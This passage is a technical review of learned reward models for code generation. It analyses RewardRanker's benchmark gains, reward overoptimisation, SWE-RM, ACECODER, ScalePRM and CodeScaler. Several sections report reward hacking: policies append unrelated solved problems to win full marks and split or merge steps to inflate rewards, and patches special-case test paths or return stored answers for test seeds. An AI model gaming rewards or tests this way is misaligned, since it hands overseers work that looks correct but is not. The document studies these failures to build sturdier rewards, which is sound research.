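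The paper doesn't give the number of new programs per task, the score that makes a failure "highly ranked", or the number of hard negatives added, so readers can't tell how much of the training set changed in the second round.

### Scores in eight languages

The main benchmark is MultiPL-E, for which Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) built small compilers that translate each HumanEval problem's function signature, comment and tests from Python into other programming languages. The model then has to write the function. RewardRanker chooses among ten programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two DeepSeek-Coder models on their own and by three versions of RewardRanker, each with a generator and a scorer of 6.7 billion parameters.

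| Language | 6.7B alone | 33B alone | Reranked, first round | Hard-negative round | Self-training round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 78.9 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| C++ | 63.4 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Java | 68.4 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| PHP | 68.9 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| TypeScript | 67.2 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| C# | 72.8 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
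| Bash | 36.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 39.6 |
| JavaScript | 72.7 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| Average | 66.1 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

First-round reranking raises the average by 3.8 points, and C++ alone accounts for about two-fifths of that. Python gains nothing, and TypeScript stays below the single-program score in all three versions. Without C++, the 33-billion-parameter model averages 69.2%, the first round 69.0% and the self-training round 69.7%. The claim that a smaller system beats the 33B model therefore depends heavily on C++.

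The hard-negative round most directly tests whether training a scorer on its own mistakes improves it, and the average falls slightly. C++ and Python improve by 2.2 and 1.3 points, while Bash loses 3.2. The self-training round does better, but the paper describes this version only as "refined with self-training examples". A figure caption mentions that the loop produces both positive examples and hard negatives. One plausible reading is that the hard-negative version adds only the new failures, while the self-training version also adds new programs that passed. If so, the correct programs may have helped more than the hard negatives did.

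From the first round to the self-training round, scores rise by 3.5 points for C++ and by 2.8 each for Python and Java, while the other five languages fall by 0.2 points on average. The solutions in CodeContests are in the same three languages that improved, with an average of 493 in C++, 281 in Python and 148 in Java per training problem. So the second round seems to have helped where the training data was concentrated and hardly anywhere else. This pattern was noticed only after the fact and rests on eight noisy numbers, but it would be easy to test with contest data in another language.

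Sorokin and colleagues also report an average of 67.1% for a smaller pair of models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In their list of models, the smaller one writes the programs, but in their discussion it ranks programs written by the larger one. The scores fit the discussion better. On Bash, the 1.3B model alone solves 12.7% of the problems, the 6.7B model alone 36.7%, and the pair 35.8%. If the smaller model is the reranker, it adds only one point to the generator's average and lowers the score in four of the eight languages. A reranker of this kind would then need to be about as large as the generator to be worth using.

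The paper also compares RewardRanker with GPT-4, which averaged 76.5% with one program per problem. The self-training version beat GPT-4 only in C++, by 79.2% to 76.4%. This comparison is now of historical interest because *Vibe Coding* reports that frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval and MBPP, and *Beyond Passing Tests* treats even the extended versions of both as legacy benchmarks for comparison with earlier work.

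### Ten programs against one

RewardRanker had ten programs per problem to choose from, while the models it beat submitted one each. All but one of the 45 figures for those models match the table in *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), which used greedy decoding. The exception is the 6.7B model's Python score, which is 78.6% in *DeepSeek-Coder* and 78.9% in the RewardRanker paper. Sorokin and colleagues, however, describe the baseline as the most probable solution from sampling among the 50 most likely tokens.

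A gain over one greedy program can come from having more programs to choose from, a better generator, or a better scorer. RewardRanker's paper doesn't report coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the ten programs is correct, which is needed to judge the scorer. If coverage were 75%, a score of 69.9% would mean that the scorer picked a correct program for 93% of the problems that had one. With coverage of 90%, the same score would mean 78%. CodeRanker's paper reports coverage, and LEVER's reports the equivalent, the score of an oracle that picks a correct program whenever there is one.

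The paper has no random-choice baseline either. Greedy decoding is a poor substitute because a randomly sampled program is often worse than the greedy one. On TypeScript, the scorer may have chosen much better than chance and still scored below greedy decoding. The paper also reports no direct measure of reranking accuracy, such as how often the scorer ranks a correct program above a wrong one, although the abstract says the method improves it.

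It is also unclear which generator produced the ten programs. The one named in the discussion is DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, the off-the-shelf model, but the training loop also produces a fine-tuned generator and then two PPO-trained ones. If the candidates came from one of these, some of the 12-point gain in C++ could come from fine-tuning on contest solutions, many of which are in C++. Running the old and new scorers on the same ten programs would show how much retraining the scorer contributed.

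According to the abstract, the 13.4-billion-parameter system is also three times faster than the 33B model, but the paper contains no timings. If the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, generating ten programs with a 6.7B model and processing them with another takes about four times as much computation as generating one program with the 33B model. The smaller system could still be faster, since a GPU can generate the ten programs in parallel.

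### How much of the gain could be chance

The benchmark is small. The copy of *MultiPL-E* that nuprl-staging hosts on Hugging Face has 161 problems each for C++, PHP and JavaScript, 159 for TypeScript, and 158 each for Java, C# and Bash, so one problem is worth about 0.6 points. The 3.5-point gain in C++ from the first round to the self-training round corresponds to five or six problems, and the 1.8-point loss in Bash to about three.

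For a score p on n problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 3.4 points for a C++ score of 75%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives 4 points for HumanEval at 50% accuracy. Two versions tested on the same problems allow a more precise comparison, because problems that both solve or both fail cancel out. If the outcomes differ on a share d of the problems, the standard error of a small difference is roughly √(d/n). The paper doesn't report d. At 10%, the standard error would be 2.5 points for one language, so the C++ gain would be only 1.4 standard errors.

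Averaging over eight languages reduces the noise, but by less than one would expect from roughly 1,280 problems, because they are translations of the same 164. With d at 10%, the standard error of a difference in averages would be 0.9 points if the languages varied independently and 2.5 points if they moved together. Neither the 1.0-point gain from the self-training round nor the 0.2-point loss from the hard-negative round is distinguishable from chance. The self-training version also scored highest of the three that the team tested on the benchmark, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

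The C++ gain from the single program to first-round reranking is much too large for this explanation. It is about 20 problems, or 3.5 standard errors even if the two methods get different results on a fifth of the problems.

Averaging over repeated runs would reduce the noise from sampling. The paper doesn't report any repeated runs, but three of RewardRanker's four C++ scores (72.3%, 77.9% and 79.2%) may be averages, because they don't correspond to any whole number of problems out of 161, whereas the DeepSeek-Coder scores do. Averaging would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

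Errors in the benchmark add to this uncertainty. The AlphaCode team inspected one passing program for each of 50 HumanEval problems and found that 30% were wrong. Their generator had only a billion parameters, and the rate would probably be lower for a stronger one. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass the tests, a scorer that prefers the correct one gets no credit for it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes most of the errors that frontier models still make on HumanEval and MBPP to noise in the datasets. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with public training data, and that models score higher on the overlapping problems.

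### The comparison with LEVER

RewardRanker solved 69.9% of the problems in MBPP, compared with 65.4% for the generator alone and 69.4% for a version of LEVER that Sorokin and colleagues rebuilt with DeepSeek-Coder models of the same sizes. The half-point gap between RewardRanker and LEVER would be two or three problems on the 500-problem set used in DeepSeek-Coder's evaluation, and LEVER's original score varied by about as much from run to run.

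A tie would still be useful, because RewardRanker chose programs without running any code, while LEVER's verifier used execution results. But the paper doesn't report how many programs the rebuilt LEVER chose from or how its verifier was trained, so the tie may reflect a weak reproduction. The MBPP table also omits the 33B model, which *DeepSeek-Coder* lists at 70.0% with a single greedy program, a score the smaller system did not beat.

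## How a generator exploits its reward model

RewardRanker's second round makes sense only if PPO changes the generator's programs in ways that make the first scorer less reliable. This can happen when the scorer overrates a rare wrong program, because training then makes that program common. Researchers call it overoptimisation when scores keep rising while true correctness stalls or falls.

### How a rare error becomes common

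In the second-largest example, the scorer gives the correct program A a score of 1.2, the wrong program B 2.0 and the crashing program C −1.5. Suppose that before training the generator writes A 30% of the time, B 1% and C 69%. If training maximises the mean score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy writes each program y with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

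The ratio of B to A therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.8/β). The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

| β | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (crashes) | Mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 69% | −0.66 | 0 |
| 1 | 81% | 6% | 13% | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 1.23 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 1.72 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1.99 | 4.5 |

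Correctness rises at first because C disappears, then falls because B displaces A. The mean score rises all the way down the table, so the reward curve alone would not show the fall in correctness.

Real training moves toward such a policy in many small updates, and it can reinforce only the programs it samples. If B has a 1% chance of being sampled, it appears in about 8% of groups of eight programs. It has the highest score in each of those groups, so its probability rises and it appears in more of the later groups.

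Best-of-n also favors B, but it can raise a program's probability at most n-fold, because a program has to be in the batch to win. With the untrained generator, best-of-10 submits B about 10% of the time and best-of-100 about 63%. The divergence between the submitted programs and the generator's own is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this expression as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound. In the example, where many samples tie, the true figure for ten samples is 1.1.

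Each further unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many samples in best-of-n. PPO isn't limited in this way, because every step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a drift penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The two kinds of pressure also add up. Suppose the scorer picks from ten programs written by the policy in the 0.6 row. Most batches contain at least one B, so the scorer picks A only 31% of the time. Without reranking, a single program from the same policy would be correct 87% of the time.

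### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure these curves carefully. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked how the gold model scored the answers. The prompts were general instructions, so the results are about text rather than programs.

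Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \gamma \log d).$$

The constants α and γ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1). Larger proxies had smaller values of γ, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. The best-of-n formula, derived from data on up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

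Ordinary noise in the proxy scores would not make the true score peak and then fall. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. If the noise and the true scores have equal variance, each extra proxy point raises the expected true score by half a point. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its rules of thumb stop working. The error in program B's score is likewise fixed, so sampling B more often doesn't average it away.

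Best-of-n improved and overoptimised at lower divergence than reinforcement learning did, so divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two. Plots of gold score against proxy score showed the methods to be similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

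Later work extended the curves to other methods and to the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length, which such training often inflates, did not prevent the decline in quality.

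Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can optimise against a scorer trained on M comparisons. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where K is the allowed divergence. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers. In their model, the quality of every answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, so the data carry no information about the other answers. The best of m such draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Divergence much beyond log M therefore buys nothing and risks overoptimisation, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 41%.

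The formula needed a test because real reward models generalise to answers they haven't seen. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then found the best gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M 57%. The gains from more data clearly shrink fast, but the exact form is less certain. The team simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers with the exponential formula above, and did not train a policy.

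### Equal as rerankers, unequal as rewards

How well a scorer reranks programs does not reliably predict how well it will work as a reward. The clearest evidence for code is in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained scorers for software agents. Each scorer takes an agent's whole trajectory (its actions and the tool outputs) and final patch, and predicts "yes" or "no" to whether the patch resolves the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

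Two early versions, scorers A and B, were almost equally useful for choosing among finished attempts, raising the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points respectively. When they were used as rewards, the policy improved smoothly with scorer A, but training with scorer B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Shum and colleagues explain the difference with two measurements that best-of-n results hide. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), or how often successful trajectories outscore failed ones. Scorer A's AUC was 0.095 higher. The other is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the trajectories into ten bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

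$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \left|\text{success rate}_k - \text{mean score}_k\right|.$$

If 60 patches score 0.9 and 60% of them work, and 40 patches score 0.2 and 10% of them work, the gaps between score and success rate are 0.3 and 0.1. Weighting each gap by its share of the patches gives an error of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. Scorer B's error was three times scorer A's.

Scores below the top one matter because reinforcement learning uses every sample. Best-of-n ignores the order of the losing candidates, but a policy update makes each of them more or less likely. If failed attempts often outscore successful ones anywhere in the group, the update changes many of these probabilities in the wrong direction.

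The argument for calibration is weaker. A perfectly calibrated scorer does not always give the same expected update as true correctness, although Shum and colleagues derive that it does. A scorer that gives every trajectory the policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its expected update is zero. A scorer that gives all successes 0.2 and all failures 0.1 is badly calibrated, yet normalising its scores within a group, as GRPO does, produces exactly the values that true correctness would give. Calibration matters more directly when engineers add the score to another reward, because the score's size then affects the total.

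AUC also has a weakness here because the team computed it over trajectories for all 500 issues together, so a scorer can raise its AUC by recognising easy issues. This ability doesn't help with reranking or GRPO, which both compare attempts at the same issue.

Why B was worse is also unclear. Both scorers learned from 20,000 trajectories, but A's data had two successes for each failure and came from several agents and sources. B's had four failures for each success and came from one source, without trajectories from the Qwen agents it was meant to judge. In the team's later experiments, changing any one of these moved AUC by less than 0.03. The collapse shows that a scorer can improve reranking and still fail as a reward, but a single pair of scorers can't show which property matters most.

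### What makes a scorer hold up

The amount of training data affected both uses. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse at reranking as the number of candidates grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to single failed attempts that received very high scores. With more than 20,000 trajectories, adding candidates generally helped. Reranking gains flattened after about 25,000, but calibration and the separation of successes from failures kept improving up to 100,000. A scorer trained on only 500 trajectories had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the scorer trained on 100,000.

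The ratio of successes to failures affected calibration much more than ranking. The table shows the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, with the total amount of data held constant.

| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Resolved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
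| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

Calibration error varies more than fourfold, while the reranking result varies by less than two points. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the 1:4 ratio gave the best reranking result (71.8%, against 71.0% for 2:1), although its calibration error was more than twice that of 2:1. Someone tuning the scorer for reranking alone could easily have chosen 1:4.

The final SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 trajectories. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. The older SWE-Gym scorer had nearly the same AUC on Flash's attempts (0.776 against 0.783), but selecting with it gave Flash only 51.2%, so AUC does not predict reranking results either. The SWE-Gym scorer's 32,000-token input limit may explain part of the difference.

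For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with the test result. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1 plus the score, one that fails earns just the score, and an unfinished one earns the score minus 0.5. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt cannot earn more than a passing one, and the score affects the ranking only among attempts with the same test result. This limits the damage from a wrong score, except when every attempt in a group fails the tests and the score alone decides which ones training reinforces.

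With this combined reward, the policy resolved 54.8% of issues on its first try, compared with 51.8% when tests alone supplied the reward, a difference of 15 issues out of 500. Training on SWE-RM's score alone gave faster early progress but a worse final result than the combined reward. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated scorer, which had itself been trained on 5,000 trajectories, solved 15.0% of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The policy trained on test results solved 30.0%, and the one trained on the combined reward solved 32.5%.

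### A learned reward against test results

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison on ordinary programming problems. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each question, then discarded the tests that a stronger coding model's solution failed. This left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on about 300,000 pairs of programs with different pass rates. They then trained each of three models twice by reinforcement learning, once with the scorer's output as the reward and once with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores over several coding benchmarks.

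| Starting model | Before training | Learned reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

The learned reward did slightly better on one model and worse on two. Its average for the base model includes both gains and losses. HumanEval rose from 61.6% to 83.5%, almost as high as with the test reward, but LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, fell from 28.7% to 25.7%. The full completion version of BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many software libraries, fell from 45.8% to 41.9%, while the test reward raised it to 48.6%.

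The same scorer was more useful as a reranker than as a training reward. Using it to choose among 64 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised that model's average from 55.2% to 57.8%, while training the model on its scores added 0.1 points. Reranking had the advantage of many programs per problem, but the result fits the pattern in SWE-RM.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the base model's shortfall to "potential reward hacking" but show no programs that exploited the scorer. Another possible cause is that the scorer was trained on output from the Instruct model, not the base model, so it was scoring unfamiliar programs.

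Their rule for choosing training pairs also left a gap that a policy could exploit. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead by more than 40 percentage points, and the worse one had to pass at least one test. With 16 tests, A and B would form a pair only if B failed at least seven. B fails only when the largest number repeats, so the two would probably never be paired. C would never appear in any pair, because it passes no tests. The rule keeps unreliable small differences in pass rate out of the training data, but it also excludes the near misses that a policy is most likely to write once it has stopped making cruder mistakes.

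### Full marks for wrong answers

The clearest documented case of a policy exploiting a learned reward comes from mathematics. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, using rewards from language models that read each solution and classified it as correct or incorrect. Two of these scorers judged each step before giving a verdict, and a third gave only the verdict.

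Without checks on the format of the answer, the policy began to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorers judged the response as a whole and gave it full marks because of the appended solution. With the two step-judging scorers, training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. With the verdict-only scorer, training looked smooth until about step 400 and then collapsed. A code generator could similarly write a wrong solution to the assigned task and add a correct solution to an easier one below it.

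Rewards for individual steps created other loopholes. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps judged correct, the policy split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step. In both cases, changing the number of steps was the easiest way to raise the reward.

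Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the majority among 16 sampled solutions. Performance matched that of training on true answers for a while, then collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Learned rewards can still be useful despite these failures. Once the team required one answer in the right format with nothing after it, training with the best scorer produced a policy that averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the known final answer.

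### Test suites have loopholes too

Gaps in a test suite also reward wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often such programs enter training data. The following figures come from the paper's November version; it first appeared in June 2026.

Rajan examined trajectories that other researchers had used to fine-tune the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. For 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, Rajan ran both versions on inputs written by a language model. On inputs that the issue described, 169 of the patches (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference.

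Not all of these are mistakes. For instance, a patch can return items in a different order and still resolve the issue. One model-based review judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873, and further reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labeled the cases. The 19.4% is therefore an upper bound on the wrong fixes among the differences the audit found, but its inputs may have missed others. The data also came from selecting trajectories for fine-tuning, so the audit doesn't show how often a policy would find such patches under reinforcement learning.

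Some of the wrong patches could only have come from fitting the tests. One contained a special case for the exact path a test checked. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers.

A more capable model is more likely to find a loophole. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would pass, it succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. Both models saw part of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

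The harm such gaps do in training is less settled. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) fixed its analysis plan in advance and trained models on 250 MBPP problems to see whether naturally occurring gaps in the tests matter. Rajan cites its result as a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) deliberately gave the policy a way to cheat. Models that learned to cheat on its tasks also cheated on HumanEval and, less often, on harder problems from the practice site LeetCode. One reading is that occasional gaps in simple tests do little damage, while a shortcut that works on many problems spreads to other tasks.

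### Defences inside training

The standard defence is the drift penalty. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it worked like early stopping. For a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the worked example, it slows the removal of C along with the spread of B. It is also weak against errors that the starting model already makes fairly often. If a program with starting probability q becomes the policy's only output, the divergence is −log q, which is 4.6 for B at 1% and only 2.3 for an error at 10%.

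Penalties in current practice can be very small. Rahman and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, so with a maximum reward of 1, the divergence would have to reach 1,000 before the penalty cancelled a full reward in the basic objective. By comparison, the divergence of best-of-60,000 in Gao's experiment was about 10.

Early stopping can avoid the decline, but detecting it in time requires a measure of correctness that the reward does not use, such as stronger tests on held-out problems. The checks have to continue throughout the run, because training in ScalePRM collapsed after 400 smooth steps. Even a well-chosen stopping point leaves errors. In the 0.6 row of the worked example, where correctness is near its peak, B is 11 times as common as before training. It accounts for 83% of the wrong programs, up from about 1%, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones that the scorer scores higher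 than correct programs.

Format checks take little compute and can stop an exploit completely, as they did with the appended problems. But someone has to know about the exploit to write the check. Program B is a well-formed line of Python, so a check on the number of steps or the position of the answer would not affect it.

None of these measures corrects B's score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what replacing the reward model during training could add. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

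$$\gamma d \log k.$$

This assumes that each new reward model is as good on the current policy's answers as the first one was on the original policy's, and that the total distance is the sum of the stages' distances. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short, and left the experiment to later work.

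## Retraining the reward model on high-scoring wrong programs

The scorer in the second-largest example will keep rating program B above program A until someone trains it on pairs that label B as the worse program, like those collected in RewardRanker's second round. A few such pairs can change a scorer more than thousands of ordinary ones, and the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shows why.

### How much one pair changes the scorer

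For a correct program with score $s_c$ and a wrong one with score $s_w$, the derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(s_c - s_w)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} = 1 - \sigma(s_c - s_w).$$

A training step therefore raises the correct program's score and lowers the wrong one's with the same weight, 1 − σ(gap). The weight is close to 0 when the correct program already scores much higher, 0.5 when the scores tie, and close to 1 when the wrong program scores much higher.

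Suppose the correct program scores 4. If the wrong program crashes and scores −2, the gap is 6 and the weight is 0.0025. If the wrong program scores 5, the gap is −1 and the weight is 0.73, about 300 times as large. In a batch with 99 easy pairs and one hard pair, the hard pair supplies 75% of the total weight.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this weighting implicit hard-example mining. But the loss can only reweight pairs already in the training data, so someone has to find hard pairs and add them first.

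The weight is also only part of the update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the update depends on how differently the scorer represents the two answers internally. In the scorer's last layer, which turns a list of features h into a score, the gradient has size

$$\bigl(1 - \sigma(s_c - s_w)\bigr)\,\lVert h_c - h_w \rVert.$$

When two programs have nearly the same features, raising one score and lowering the other pulls the same parameters in opposite directions, and most of the change cancels out. A and B are probably such a pair. With the scores used earlier (1.2, 2.0 and −1.5), the weight is 0.69 for A and B and 0.06 for A and C. If the features of A and B are 11 times closer together than those of A and C, the larger weight no longer produces a larger change in the parameters.

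Xie and Bai's team found that, among pairs with the same score gap, gradients grew with this distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the smallest gradients came from the reasoning category, which includes correct programs paired with subtly flawed ones. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, improved accuracy in that category by over 5%. RewardRanker pairs programs with the smallest edit distance, which selects this same kind of pair, so its near misses may have changed the scorer less than their weights suggest.

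### What to expect from a second and third round

Tests label hard negatives, and a wrong label on a high-scoring program carries the same large weight as a right one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how tests can reject a correct patch over a detail the task never specified. Selecting high-scoring failures concentrates such errors.

Suppose the scorer ranks 1,000 programs highly, 900 of them correct, and the tests reject 5% of correct programs and 90% of wrong ones. The rejected programs, 90 wrong and 45 correct, become the new hard negatives. If retraining raises the number of correct programs in the next 1,000 to 980, the tests reject 18 wrong programs and 49 correct ones. Nearly three quarters of the hard negatives are now correct, and training on them would lower the scores of correct programs. So if the tests stay the same, a third round of retraining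 could do harm even if the second helped.

Repetition does not average these errors away. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that a false pass is tied to a particular task and persists, while random noise changes with every attempt. If B passes the tests, every round will add it to the programs labeled correct.

A narrow set of negatives causes a different problem. After many pairs like A and B, the scorer might learn to prefer programs that remove duplicates, whatever the task. If a task asks for the second-highest score with ties counted, B is correct and A is wrong, and the retrained scorer would get this pair wrong. Accuracy would probably improve on tasks like those in the new data and fall on others, with little change in the average. Keeping the old pairs in the training set should limit the losses.

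In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a related failure with a simulated running robot. They trained a policy and a reward function together, froze the reward function, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of data collection improved its performance but worsened the new policy's. They suspect that the comparisons used to train the reward function came mostly from good running, so it gave poor guidance about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with. If most of RewardRanker's new pairs came from the end of the first PPO run, its scorer could likewise be unreliable on the cruder programs that the next generator writes first.

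A new generator can exploit errors in the reward model that the old one never did. If so, correctness should still rise and then fall in each round, but the fall should come later and involve different mistakes.

RewardRanker averaged 69.9% in the first round, and the two versions of the second round averaged 69.7% and 70.9%. These results aren't enough to settle any of this, and Sorokin and colleagues reported no third round.

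### CodeScaler

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took their training pairs from a generator while it was learning. They trained the generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, using test results as the reward. The generator wrote eight programs per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. After discarding everything from the first 100 of 250 training steps, the team had 52,574 pairs, which they used to retrain Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters.

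They also added pairs, about 30% of the data, in which the wrong program was a solution to a different problem. These pairs were meant to stop a generator from earning high scores with irrelevant code. On held-out data that included such mismatches, the extra pairs raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.911 to 0.990.

CodeScaler's method differs from RewardRanker's in two ways. Its generator was trained on test results, so its failed programs are not exploits of the scorer, and nobody selected them for high scores. CodeScaler therefore tests whether the output of a generator in training makes good data, and provides less evidence about hard negatives.

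CodeScaler has two safeguards when it serves as a reward. First, a response gets a reward of 0 unless it contains a single block of code that parses as valid Python. Second, a valid program with raw score z gets a reward of ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. Without this formula, a valid program with a negative score would get a lower reward than one that doesn't parse. The formula squeezes low scores together and leaves high ones almost unchanged. For example, a raw score of −2 becomes 0.13 and a raw score of 5 becomes 5.007. Early in training, the share of invalid responses rose to between 30% and 37%. By step 250 it was about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter generator and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

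The table compares two rewards, CodeScaler and test results. Each figure is the average share of correct programs across four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and a set of Codeforces problems.

| Training problems | Generator | Before training | Test reward | CodeScaler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 25.0% | 37.0% | 38.6% |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.8% | 39.1% | 43.3% |
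| KodCode | 8B | 25.0% | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| KodCode | 14B | 31.8% | 37.7% | 39.4% |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 25.0% | 35.4% | 36.1% |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.8% | 38.4% | 40.6% |

This reverses the result in ACECODER, where the test reward beat the learned one on two of three models. The scores have no error bars, and some of the six differences are small, but all are in the same direction.

A scorer trained on test results can be a better reward than the test results themselves, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer-grained scores. When all eight programs for a problem fail, they receive the same test reward, which gives GRPO no training signal, but a learned score still ranks them. None of their experiments isolates this effect. On DeepCoder, the scorer had also been trained on test results for the same problems it later scored, so the tests still shaped the reward indirectly.

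KodCode and rStarCoder consist of synthetic problems with automatically generated tests, which can be weak. One rStarCoder problem allows inputs up to 30, but its tests only go up to 9, so a recursive solution passes even though it would take far too long on larger inputs.

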